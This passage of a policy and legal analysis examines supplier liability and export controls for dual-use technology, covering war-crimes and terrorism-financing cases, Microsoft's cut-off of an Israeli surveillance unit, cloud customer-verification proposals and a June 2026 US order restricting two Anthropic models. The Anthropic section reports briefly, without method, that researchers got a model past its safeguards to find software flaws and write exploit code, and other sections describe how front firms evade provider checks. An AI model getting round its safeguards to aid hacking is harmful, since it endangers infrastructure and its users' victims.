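European prosecutors have won convictions against suppliers in cases that an American civil plaintiff might have lost. In the 1980s Frans van Anraat, a Dutch trader, sold Iraq more than a thousand tonnes of thiodiglycol, a chemical used in the textile industry and in making mustard gas. Iraq dropped mustard gas on Iranian soldiers and civilians and on its own Kurdish villages. In December 2005 a court in The Hague convicted van Anraat of complicity in war crimes, and after appeals his sentence was sixteen and a half years.

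Van Anraat had no quarrel with the victims and seems to have wanted only the money. He said he had thought the chemical was for textiles, but the judges did not believe him. He had kept selling it after the United Nations confirmed that Iraq was using gas, and they found he knew that Iraq would make gas from the chemical and use it. They did not have to trace his chemical to each bomb, because he had provided so much of Iraq's supply.

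The prosecution also charged him with complicity in genocide against the Kurds. The trial court thought the attacks on them were genocide but acquitted him because the prosecution had not proved he knew the Iraqi leadership meant to destroy the Kurds as a group. The same chemical sales therefore made him an accomplice only to the crime he knew about.

Lafarge, a French cement company, ran a factory in northern Syria until September 2014. To keep it open, it paid armed groups, including Islamic State, for safe passage and raw materials. In 2022 it pleaded guilty in New York to conspiring to provide material support to terrorist organisations, and agreed to pay $778 million. In April 2026 a Paris court convicted the company and several former managers of financing terrorism and fined the company €1.125 million.

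Knowledge mattered in the French case too, but less than it had in van Anraat's. Under French law, a person commits this offence by providing funds while knowing that someone will use them for terrorism, even if no attack follows. The prosecution had to prove what the managers knew about the payments, but did not have to link any of the money to a killing. Van Anraat's court had to consider what the buyer would make with his product, while Islamic State's use for cash needed little explanation.

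In a separate investigation, French judges are considering whether Lafarge was complicit in crimes against humanity. France's highest court ruled in the case in 2021 that an accomplice need not share the killers' aims, and that knowingly paying millions to a purely criminal organisation can be enough, even if the motive is to protect a business. In *Smith & Wesson*, the American justices looked for a defendant who wanted the crime to succeed, and under that test Lafarge's motive would have been a good defence.

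American prosecutors can pursue suppliers more easily than American plaintiffs can, because the material support law requires only that the supplier knew it was dealing with a designated group or one that engages in terrorism. Lafarge pleaded guilty under that law. The law's definition of material support is as broad as the one victims use in suits against Iran, so an AI company that knowingly ran a model for the Houthis would risk prosecution whatever its reasons. The French offence covers property of any kind, which makes it broader than the treaty that excluded the Buk launcher, but it is unclear whether a French court would count model weights as property.

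### The EU's new product rules

European victims may have another claim under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI systems, as a product. People injured by a defective product can claim without proving that anyone was careless. The directive also covers damage to private property and data. It excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. This exempts hobbyists, but possibly not a company that publishes a model to attract customers.

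The directive makes defects and causation easier to prove. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume the defect or the causal link when technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. The European Commission had proposed a companion law to ease claims based on an AI company's fault, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

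These rules suit accidents better than attacks. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect in its reasonably foreseeable use, so a model that competently wrote the code a militia asked for may not be defective. The victim would have a better claim against the maker of the software that the militia broke into. If a hospital's system had a security hole, its maker cannot reduce its liability by pointing out that a hacker exploited the hole. After an AI-assisted attack, the company whose product was attacked is therefore more likely to be liable under the directive than the company whose model found the security hole.

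| Claim | What the firm must have known | Link to the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence in Texas | Nothing for certain, but it should have foreseen the danger | The harm would not have happened without its carelessness |
| US Antiterrorism Act, aiding and abetting | That it was helping in the wrong, with more knowledge needed if the help was small | Substantial help |
| Dutch complicity in war crimes | That the buyer would use the goods for the crime | A contribution to the crime |
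| French financing of terrorism | Where the money would go | None |
| EU product liability | Nothing | The defect caused the damage, which a court may presume |

### Should the supplier pay?

The case for making suppliers pay begins with Russia, which will not compensate the hospital's patients, just as it has not paid the relatives of those who died on MH17. The chip companies can pay, and they decide whom they sell to. Regulators have not pressed them very hard over Russia. Between January 2025 and November 2026, the US Commerce Department imposed six penalties on companies over exports to Russia, worth $5.6 million in total, according to a law firm's count cited by YAC News. In the same period, it fined one company $252 million over exports to China. If victims cannot sue either, a careless seller risks little.

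The companies answer that Russia chose to fire the missile. They argue that a maker of ordinary chips cannot follow each one through four resellers, and that if the presence of its chip in a weapon were enough to make it liable, it would have to compensate victims of other countries' wars. It would protect itself by refusing to sell to whole regions, and honest buyers there would lose access to its chips. The Washington Legal Foundation, a business-minded legal group, filed a brief against such suits in the *Cisco* case, and in *Cisco Systems v. Doe I* (2026) it welcomed the end of what it called attempts "to impose massive liability". On this view, officials should decide which sales are too dangerous, because they have the intelligence and can weigh the diplomatic consequences. Officials are also enforcing the existing rules. The head of the Commerce Department's export bureau told Congress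 that its penalties rose more than eighteenfold from 2024 to 2025.

Victims can reply that negligence law requires only reasonable care. A chip company that checked its distributors and acted on warnings would win its case even if Russia obtained its chips. A company that didn't would lose only if the victim could also prove causation, which the Dallas plaintiffs could not. The size of a damages award is a poor reason not to pay it when the injuries are equally large.

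Fitzwater's question about ordinary care raises a harder objection. Chip exporters at least have written rules about knowing their customers, but there is no agreed list of checks that a company should make before it rents out a server or publishes a model. A jury would have to invent one after a disaster, with the disaster in mind. Legislators therefore have good reason to write the checks down and let courts enforce them, but the lack of a list does not justify protecting a company that already knew of the misuse.

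Liability is easiest to justify for a supplier that adapted its product to the harm or kept supplying it after a specific warning. Its own files can be used to prove what it knew, and it could have avoided liability simply by stopping. American law now does almost the opposite. The Falun Gong plaintiffs accused Cisco of designing a system for persecution but had no law to sue under. The Ukrainians accused the chip companies of much less, yet had a claim that a judge was willing to recognise if they could prove the link.

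## Microsoft and Unit 8200: what a cloud provider can see and stop

Once a cloud company learns that a customer is misusing its service, it can act more easily than a chip maker can, because the customer's work runs on the company's own machines. In 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to the Israeli military after journalists reported that Unit 8200, an intelligence unit, was keeping Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Unit 8200 is a state unit, not a proxy, and Microsoft always knew who its customer was. A militia renting servers through a front firm would be harder to detect.

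### From the Guardian's report to the cut-off

Unit 8200 is the Israeli military's surveillance agency. In late 2021 its commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, near Seattle. Sariel wanted to move large amounts of secret intelligence into Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, and won Nadella's support for a separate, customised area there. This account comes from a Guardian investigation reproduced in AURDIP's *‘A million calls an hour’*. According to Amnesty International, the unit used Azure for a system that collected, replayed and analysed millions of civilians' calls from Gaza and the West Bank.

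The Guardian published its findings with +972 Magazine and Local Call on 6 August 2025. Microsoft had already reviewed its work for the Israeli military once, after earlier press reports. In May, Microsoft (2025) said it had interviewed dozens of employees, hired an outside firm and found no evidence that anyone had used its cloud or AI services to harm people in Gaza. It also said it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what Israel's defence ministry ran on other companies' clouds.

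On 15 August Microsoft announced a second review, by the law firm Covington & Burling, and said its standard terms prohibit customers from storing data obtained through mass surveillance of civilians. On 25 September, seven weeks after the Guardian's report, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services. Unlike Meta with its Llama licence, Microsoft could enforce its terms by switching the services off.

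The reviewers examined Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages without opening the ministry's files. They found evidence about the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. This evidence supported parts of the Guardian's account, but the reviewers could not tell from it whose calls were in the files. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources outside Microsoft "had information we could not access".

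Microsoft probably held many of the same records in May, but by August it also had what it called "additional and precise allegations" about a particular unit and kind of data. Business records like these are useful for checking a suspicion, but a company with many thousands of customers is unlikely to become suspicious by reading their storage bills.

### What Microsoft knew before August

The 2021 meeting is evidence that Microsoft's senior management knew a surveillance agency wanted to store intelligence on the company's servers, but not that they knew the material would include ordinary people's phone calls. They could have asked before agreeing, though failing to ask is not by itself wilful blindness.

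Some Microsoft employees in Israel may have known more than the company did. In its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, Microsoft promised to look more closely at how it manages security clearances in certain countries. An employee with a clearance may know what a military customer is doing and be legally forbidden to tell the employer. Microsoft also promised stricter checks before it signs national security contracts, and it has opened a channel for employees to report concerns anonymously. These measures could alert Microsoft to misuse without anyone reading a customer's files.

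### What Microsoft kept supplying

*Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians* (Davies and Abraham, 2025) reports that Microsoft told Israeli officials Unit 8200 had broken the company's terms of service. Microsoft did not name the unit publicly and declined to tell reporters whether Unit 8200 was involved, according to AP's *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products*. Israel's defense ministry still buys software, professional services, cloud services and AI services such as translation, and Microsoft continues to help protect Israel's networks.

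After the Guardian's report, the Israeli military first denied that Microsoft stored or processed data for it. After the cut-off, an Israeli security official said anonymously that the decision would not harm the military's operations. Microsoft gave the ministry a chance to show that it had kept to the terms, and the services stayed off. Microsoft cites press reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competitor's cloud.

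Critics thought Microsoft had done too little. Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft Should Avoid Contributing to Rights Abuses* (2025) describes a letter in which several rights groups asked the company to suspend all business contributing to serious abuses by Israeli government bodies. In May 2026 EFF, an American digital rights group, and four others demanded that Microsoft publish its findings, and the summary of them appeared the next month. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* objects that nobody had examined the data's contents and that the summary does not mention staff departures at Microsoft Israel.

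Others have gone to data protection regulators, who can order a company to hand over information that journalists cannot get. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Data protection complaint filed against Microsoft in Ireland* reports that the Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained to Ireland's regulator that Microsoft's processing of the calls had facilitated war crimes. On 7 December 2026 two groups asked the Dutch regulator to investigate Al Munasseq, an app that Palestinians must use to request Israeli permits for work or medical care. Anadolu's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli ‘apartheid’ via military permit app* reports that they cite a whistleblower's records, which Amnesty's technical staff reviewed, as evidence that Microsoft's Dutch servers run parts of the app. Such a complaint does not have to attribute conduct to a state or trace an injury to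 the company, the requirement that defeated the Ukrainians suing the chip makers.

### What a cloud company can observe

Microsoft's review relied on the kinds of records most cloud companies keep. *Governing Through the Cloud* sorts these records by who collects them and how easily a customer could falsify them. The table's last column applies the paper's findings to State A's front firm in the blackout example.

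| Information | Does the cloud company have it? | Can the customer disguise it? | What it would reveal about the militia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, billing address, payment card, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it | The front firm's details, true or false |
| Type of chips rented, and for how long | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all | A few servers, in use for weeks |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, at some cost in speed | Probably someone running a finished model |
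| How hard each chip is working | Some companies do | Partly, at some cost in speed | Much the same |
| Code, data and the model itself | Normally no | Already hidden | Nothing |

The details that identify a customer are the easiest to fake. Billing records are very hard to fake, but thousands of honest customers have similar records.

Cloud companies can learn something about a customer's work from patterns of use. In one experiment, software trained on technical readings from more than 3,000 jobs on AI chips told ten kinds of AI model apart with 95 per cent accuracy. Researchers mostly ran the jobs in such studies themselves, and real customers' jobs would be more varied. An error rate of 5 per cent might also be too high if each error meant reporting an innocent customer to the government. Even a perfect classifier would not help much here, because a model that finds weaknesses in a power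 grid uses chips in much the same way as one that answers customers' questions.

To tell those apart, the company would have to look at the customer's data. Cloud companies promise not to look without permission unless they need to keep the system working or the law compels them. Some now offer confidential computing, in which the chip seals off the customer's work even from the company that owns the machine. The same technology may one day let customers prove a chosen fact about their work, such as that they ran a safety test, without revealing anything else, but State A's front firm would not volunteer such proof.

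Cloud companies can easily cut off an account and routinely do so, but they cannot currently block one particular model without inspecting the customer's code or data.

### Shell companies and resellers

Microsoft knew that its customer was Israel's defence ministry but not what the ministry was storing. If a proxy were using the service, the cloud company would not know who its customer was either.

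Suppose an officer of State A registers a company in a third country and pays a local resident to act as its director. The company opens a cloud account with genuine papers that match the public register. The cloud provider could also ask for the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the business. The usual American definition covers anyone who holds at least 25 per cent or exercises substantial control. If five people each hold 20 per cent on State A's behalf, none of them reaches the ownership threshold on paper. The provider would have to find out who gives them orders, and no register records that.

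A reseller hides the customer differently, by buying computing power in bulk and selling it in small amounts under its own contracts. The cloud company's records then show one large, steady customer, and only the reseller has the front firm's name. If the front firm went through two resellers, investigators would need both sets of records, perhaps from countries that don't answer State B's requests. Chips reach Russia through similar chains, but investigators can read the maker's marks on a chip they find in a missile, while with rented computing they have only the logs.

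Stopping the militia would be easier than identifying who was behind it. If State B could tell the cloud company which server the attack was coming from, the company could shut that server down without knowing who was paying. That would end this attack, but State B would still have nobody to hold to account.

### Proposals to make cloud companies check

Banks have had to identify their customers for decades, and several proposals would extend this duty to cloud companies. The most detailed early proposal is Egan and Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). It would apply only to customers using about as much computing power as it took to train the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train.

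A cloud company would have to verify such a customer's registration, directors and beneficial owners, ask what the computing was for, and look into anyone the customer re-rented it to. It would watch for changes in use, keep records of which customers it accepted and refused, and report high-risk customers to the government, including those on sanctions lists and possibly those with unexplained funding. The government could order it to suspend a customer. Egan and Heim also want penalties large enough to make companies comply, because American regulators did not enforce the banks' reporting rules between 1972 and 1985 and few banks followed them. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000. Customers then began splitting up their transactions to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold, and Egan and Heim expect AI developers to try something similar.

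The US Commerce Department proposed a broader rule on 29 January 2024. It drew on President Trump's January 2021 order and President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *Who I(aa)S Your Foreign Customer?* (2024). The department's reason was similar to the blackout example, in that foreign hackers had used American cloud services to steal data, spy and target critical infrastructure (Friedman, *Commerce Dept. proposes rule establishing parameters to verify foreign customers*, 2024).

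Blank Rome's *US Department of Commerce Publishes Proposed Rule Imposing Know Your Customer* describes the rule's three parts. American cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have to run programmes to identify foreign customers. The department could restrict or ban access for certain foreign persons or countries. Companies would also have to report foreign customers they knew to be training large AI models that hackers could use. The identification duty had no size threshold and included resellers, so it would have covered State A's front firm, unlike Egan and Heim's scheme.

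Cloud companies disliked the breadth of the Commerce Department's proposed know-your-customer rule. Its definition of cloud services included proxy services and the systems that look up website addresses, according to Slack, Duffy and colleagues, in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*. In its *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), the industry group i2Coalition asked that companies be allowed to rely on customers' own statements about the AI models they were training. That would be easy, but it would miss customers who lie. A presidential advisory committee had already criticised checking every foreign customer as ineffective against hackers, intrusive and bad for American firms.

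The department did not finish the rule under Biden. Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025 but left the 2021 order in place. In March 2025 the rule was still a proposal, according to *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

A third proposal, Luo's *From Compute to Coercion* (2026), begins with international law. It addresses influence campaigns, hacking and surveillance that together put pressure on a state, even though no single operation amounts to force or clearly to unlawful intervention. Luo places the duty of due diligence on states, which would carry it out by regulating the companies on their territory, and does not claim that companies themselves owe a general duty under international law. How much a company had to do would depend on how likely and severe the harm was, what the company knew, how much control it had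 over the infrastructure, what means it reasonably had and how much leverage it had over the customer.

By these criteria, Microsoft owed more care than an ordinary host because it had set aside part of its cloud for a surveillance agency. A company renting one server to an unfamiliar firm would owe little until it received a warning. Luo's approach would also give juries the written list of checks that cloud companies now lack. The argument is unlikely to persuade the United States, which does not accept the duty as binding in cyberspace, but it may persuade the governments of countries such as the Netherlands and Ireland, which host American cloud companies' servers and European offices.

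### Objections to customer checks

The first worry is privacy. Egan and Heim expect a backlash against any rule requiring cloud companies to inspect customers' work, and they propose none. Their scheme uses registration papers and billing records, which the company already has. *Governing Through the Cloud* adds that very large customers are companies, which privacy law protects less than it protects people. This argument works for a customer spending $50 million but not for small accounts, such as a militia's, because many of them belong to individuals. Privacy can also be a reason for checks. Microsoft's promise of confidentiality protected the Israeli ministry's files, but the people whose calls were in those files had not agreed to have them collected or stored.

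Another objection is that customers will go elsewhere, as Unit 8200 reportedly planned to do. Egan and Heim concede that the United States could drive customers to countries with looser rules if it acted alone. They suggest an international body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, and they want cloud companies to share information about suspicious customers. Competition law may restrict such sharing, though some techniques let two companies identify the customers they have in common without revealing the rest.

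A sponsor and its proxy can also avoid cloud companies. The GRU's disinformation group in Moscow used its own server, but the US Treasury learned that the GRU had helped pay for it. Checks that push a sponsor off the public cloud may force it to support its proxy more directly, which leaves more evidence.

The hardest problem is that a proxy's use would be small. Biden's order set the reporting threshold for training at 10²⁶ calculations. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ a second. A server with eight of them, running flat out for 30 days (about 2.6 million seconds), would do

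8 × 10¹⁵ × 2.6 × 10⁶ ≈ 2 × 10²²

calculations, or about one five-thousandth of the threshold. That is ample for a militia running a finished model. Egan and Heim left such cases out on purpose, because monitoring every AI model would produce too much information to be useful and burden the whole industry. They note that less advanced models can already help hackers, and would leave that danger to intelligence agencies and other safeguards.

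They do suggest combining their scheme with the 2021 order, so that all customers would undergo a light check and the largest a thorough one. A light check would not stop State A, whose front firm has genuine papers. It would be more useful after the blackout, when State B's investigators had found the server and wanted to know who had rented it. A director's name, a bank account or the addresses used to log in might lead them to State A's officer. In the deterrence formula, this would raise State A's chance of being identified, but only if the cloud company and every reseller had kept their records, including those of small customers who had raised no suspicion.

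## The June 2026 order against Anthropic: export controls on models

Microsoft cut off Unit 8200 after journalists had reported what the unit was storing. In June 2026 the US government restricted two of Anthropic's AI models before anyone had publicly connected them to an attack. It used export controls, which governments normally apply to goods such as chips, machine tools and chemicals. For eighteen days Anthropic needed a licence to let foreigners use the models, so it switched them off for everyone.

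### How export control works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the main American law on goods with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies it through the Export Administration Regulations. According to *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision by GAO, Congress's audit office, the department keeps a list of controlled items and can require a licence to export them, re-export them or transfer them within a foreign country. Whether an exporter needs a licence usually depends on the destination, so the same chip may need one for some countries but not others.

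Re-export means sending an item from one foreign country to another. A Malaysian firm that buys a controlled American chip needs American permission to sell it to a buyer in China. Some rules also cover goods made abroad with American technology. In June 2026 BIS fined the German company Bosch about $36 million because two of its German subsidiaries had used such technology to make sensors and software that Bosch knew were for Huawei (Miller & Chevalier, *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update*, 2026).

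An item that is not on the list can still need a licence because of its end use or end user. The exporter must apply if it knows, for example, that the item is for a missile programme or for the military intelligence service of China or Russia. Under the regulations, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it from a deliberate failure to look. Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, pleaded guilty in 2025 to exporting without a licence. According to BIS, it had "reason to know" that one customer was an alias for China's National University of Defense Technology, and it sold to a related firm after its lawyers had noticed warning signs. The case cost Cadence $140 million in penalties and forfeitures.

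BIS can also require a single company to get a licence for certain transactions by sending it a private "is-informed" letter, which takes effect at once. Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, often before it issued a wider public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but BIS does not need their approval to send an is-informed letter.

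Finally, the rules cover "deemed exports". If a laboratory in California gives controlled source code to an Indian engineer on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to India. American citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign. The regulations do not cover information that its owner has published without restrictions, which is important for open-weight models.

### The Diffusion Rule

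In its last days in office, the Biden administration put model weights on the control list for the first time, through the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The rule covered advanced chips and the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, the same threshold as in Biden's order on AI. It sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies were exempt from licensing, most other countries could expect approval, and China and others could expect refusal.

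Open-weight models were exempt, however powerful. Reddie (2026) explains in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that nobody can practically contain weights once their maker has published them. The rule also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, since a foreign buyer could download the open one instead. The rule would therefore have applied to a firm that privately sent its best weights to a server abroad, but not if the firm had published them.

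Sources disagree about how the rule ended. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that President Trump rescinded it immediately on returning to office. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* dates the rescission to May 2025. The official documents support neither account. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, and companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it. On 13 May, Commerce announced in a press release that it had told its officials not to enforce the rule. The web version of the release described the rescission as "announced", while a PDF version dated the day before described it as "initiated".

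When GAO asked about the rule's status, Commerce replied in January 2026 that it had only begun the process of repealing it and that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. GAO concluded in May 2026 that the rule remained legally in effect, and that the policy of not enforcing it was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. BIS formally repealed most of the rule on 19 November 2026, including the entry for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

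In June 2026, the regulations still contained a control on model weights that the government had promised not to enforce. Even if enforced, it would have been of little use against Anthropic's customers, because they never receive the weights.

### From the letter to the withdrawal

In April 2026 Anthropic gave an earlier Mythos model to a limited group of companies and institutions, warning that it was too good at finding security flaws to distribute widely. On 9 June it released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5 went to invited partners for cyber defence. The public got Fable 5, the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, which passed questions about hacking or biology to a weaker model (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release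 and approved it (Dawn, 2026, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*).

Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raised this with the administration on 11 June, as Schneider (2026) recounts in *Emergency Pod*.

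At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence to export either model to any country or to give any foreign national access, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobeying. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic shut both models down for everyone, including Americans. It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

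Over the weekend more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. On Monday 15 June Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department. Two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask what law and evidence the order was based on. On 23 June Legion, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to have the order struck down.

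In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees and to its own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the department had evaluated "diversion risks", the risks that the model would reach someone other than the approved users. Fable 5 stayed blocked. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the requirements again, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. The same day, OpenAI said that at the administration's request it would release its new model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved.

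The government lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back online the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It had also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and faster warnings about ways around its safeguards.

Accounts differ on how dangerous Fable 5 was. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the flaw made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique was narrow and that applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It later reported that every model it tried, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had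 a lot of money at stake, but this claim is specific enough for others to test. The government has given much less detail. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks.

### Two legal grounds and the trouble with remote access

Lutnick cited two provisions in the first letter, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. One export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS tell a company it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain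 countries. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models.

That fear is reasonable and resembles the blackout example, in which a foreign intelligence service obtains a model for its militia. But Section 744.22 concerns a fixed set of countries, while the order applied to every country. A Canadian lawyer using Fable 5 to read contracts needed a licence, just as a Russian intelligence officer did. The four members of Congress asked whether Commerce had also skipped the consultation and public notice that the Act requires before officials name a technology as emerging, according to the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026).

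Critics also raised the more basic objection that using a model remotely may not be an export at all. The foreign customer receives answers, but the weights stay on servers in the United States. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software over the internet is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. In 2016 it added that potential access to technology does not by itself count as releasing it. Harvard Law Review points out that even giving a foreigner in the United States a program's object code, the form that computers run, is not a deemed export. Object code reveals more about how a program works than talking to a model reveals about the model.

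The House of Representatives seems to have shared this reading, since it passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to give BIS power over remote access. The bill is decent evidence that BIS did not already have that power, though legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt.

Commerce's best reply would be that a model may be exporting technology when it explains to a foreigner how to build a controlled item, because the regulations define technology by what the information is for, regardless of who or what produced it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes tests in which the Law Reform Institute put plain questions to models from four leading American developers. Each model produced information that would probably count as controlled military data in at least one category. Nobody checked the answers by building anything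 from them.

This theory would justify controls on particular answers, but Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole and did not name any controlled items they might help someone make. To defend a ban on every foreign user, Commerce would have had to argue that Fable 5's safeguards were too weak to block dangerous answers, the point Sacks and Anthropic disputed.

Another possible argument relies on distillation, which means training a new model on another model's answers to huge numbers of questions. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of this. But people can also reconstruct source code from object code with enough effort, and the regulations still don't treat object code as a release.

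The government withdrew the requirement a week after Legion sued, before any court had ruled on these arguments. If Commerce is right that access is an export, companies that run models face severe consequences. Just Security argues that the company that runs a model would be the exporter of its answers, and that civil liability is strict, so the company would not automatically be excused if a user tricked the model. If such a requirement had covered OpenAI's models when the CyberAv3ngers, hackers linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, were using them, every answer before OpenAI closed the accounts could have been a violation, even though OpenAI did not know who the users were. That is far broader liability than a supplier faces under any American civil claim.

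A company in that position would have to find out who its users are. During the shutdown, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to let it collect data on citizenship and nationality. Checking nationality would catch honest foreigners more reliably than spies, who can use false identities. A front firm registered in Delaware would also look like an American customer, because a company incorporated in the United States does not count as foreign.

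### China's draft list

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, AI agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas but not foreigners' use of them through a website, an app or an API. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and other open-source exports would go through a simpler licensing process. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

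China's draft therefore treats remote access the way Lutnick's critics say American law does. Under the draft, installing a model abroad is an export, but answering foreigners' questions with a model running in China is not. This distinction is easy to apply but odd as a way to prevent misuse, one of the ministry's stated aims, because a foreign hacker can get the same help from an API as from an installed copy.

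The draft would also not have covered the cases that investigators have documented. Alibaba had already published the model that APT28 used against Ukraine. The hackers who used DeepSeek either downloaded public weights or used the company's service, neither of which would need a licence. The draft might cover a Chinese company that installed an unpublished model on a militia's servers abroad, if the ministry objected.

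If the ministry approved such a deal, the militia's attacks would still not be China's acts, but the approval would be evidence that Beijing knew of the transfer.

### Chips and rented computing power

Chips are easier to license than models because somebody has to ship them. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) describes the guidance on chips that Commerce issued the day it announced it would stop enforcing the Diffusion Rule. The guidance explained that, under the end-use rules, a supplier could need a licence if it knew that chips, or computing power rented from a cloud company, would be used to train models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence on behalf of firms headquartered in China and other arms-embargoed countries. It also set out how to avoid selling to people who would divert the chips. The guidance mostly explained existing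 law, but a seller who had read it would find it harder to plead ignorance.

Since then, the United States has loosened some export controls and tightened others. In January 2026 Commerce relaxed its controls on selling some advanced chips to China, on conditions that include buyers screening out unauthorised remote users. On 31 May BIS (2026) reminded exporters that they still needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in any country. The letter to Anthropic followed twelve days later. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, complained to Schneider that Canadians could not use American models while loopholes let the chips used to make such models go to China.

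Companies that could not buy advanced American chips could still rent access to them. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes suspicions that Megaspeed, a data centre company with an office in Singapore, had sold Chinese firms remote access to American chips. BIS issued a rule to address this in November 2026. A company now needs a licence to export advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to firms headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The requirement also applies if a data centre that already has the chips starts serving such customers.

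BIS thereby avoided the question raised by the Anthropic order. Moving a chip is certainly an export, so BIS did not have to decide whether renting one out is too. Data centres already serving these customers have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's legal claims about past rentals contestable.

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of calculations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100 does about 1,000 trillion calculations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 16,000 units:

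12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips

The militia's eight-chip server in the blackout example would account for about 1 per cent of that. Like the reporting threshold in Biden's order, this one would miss a proxy that only ran a finished model.

| Measure | What needs a licence | Use through a website or API | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Diffusion Rule, January 2025, now mostly repealed | Advanced chips and the weights of the strongest closed models | Not covered | Exempt |
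| Order to Anthropic, 12 to 30 June 2026 | Any foreigner's access to two named models | Covered | Not at issue, since Anthropic published none |
| China's draft, October 2026 | Deploying restricted models overseas | Exempt | Exempt |
| US rule on rented compute, November 2026 | Chips for data centres that serve certain foreign firms on a large scale | Not covered | Not covered |

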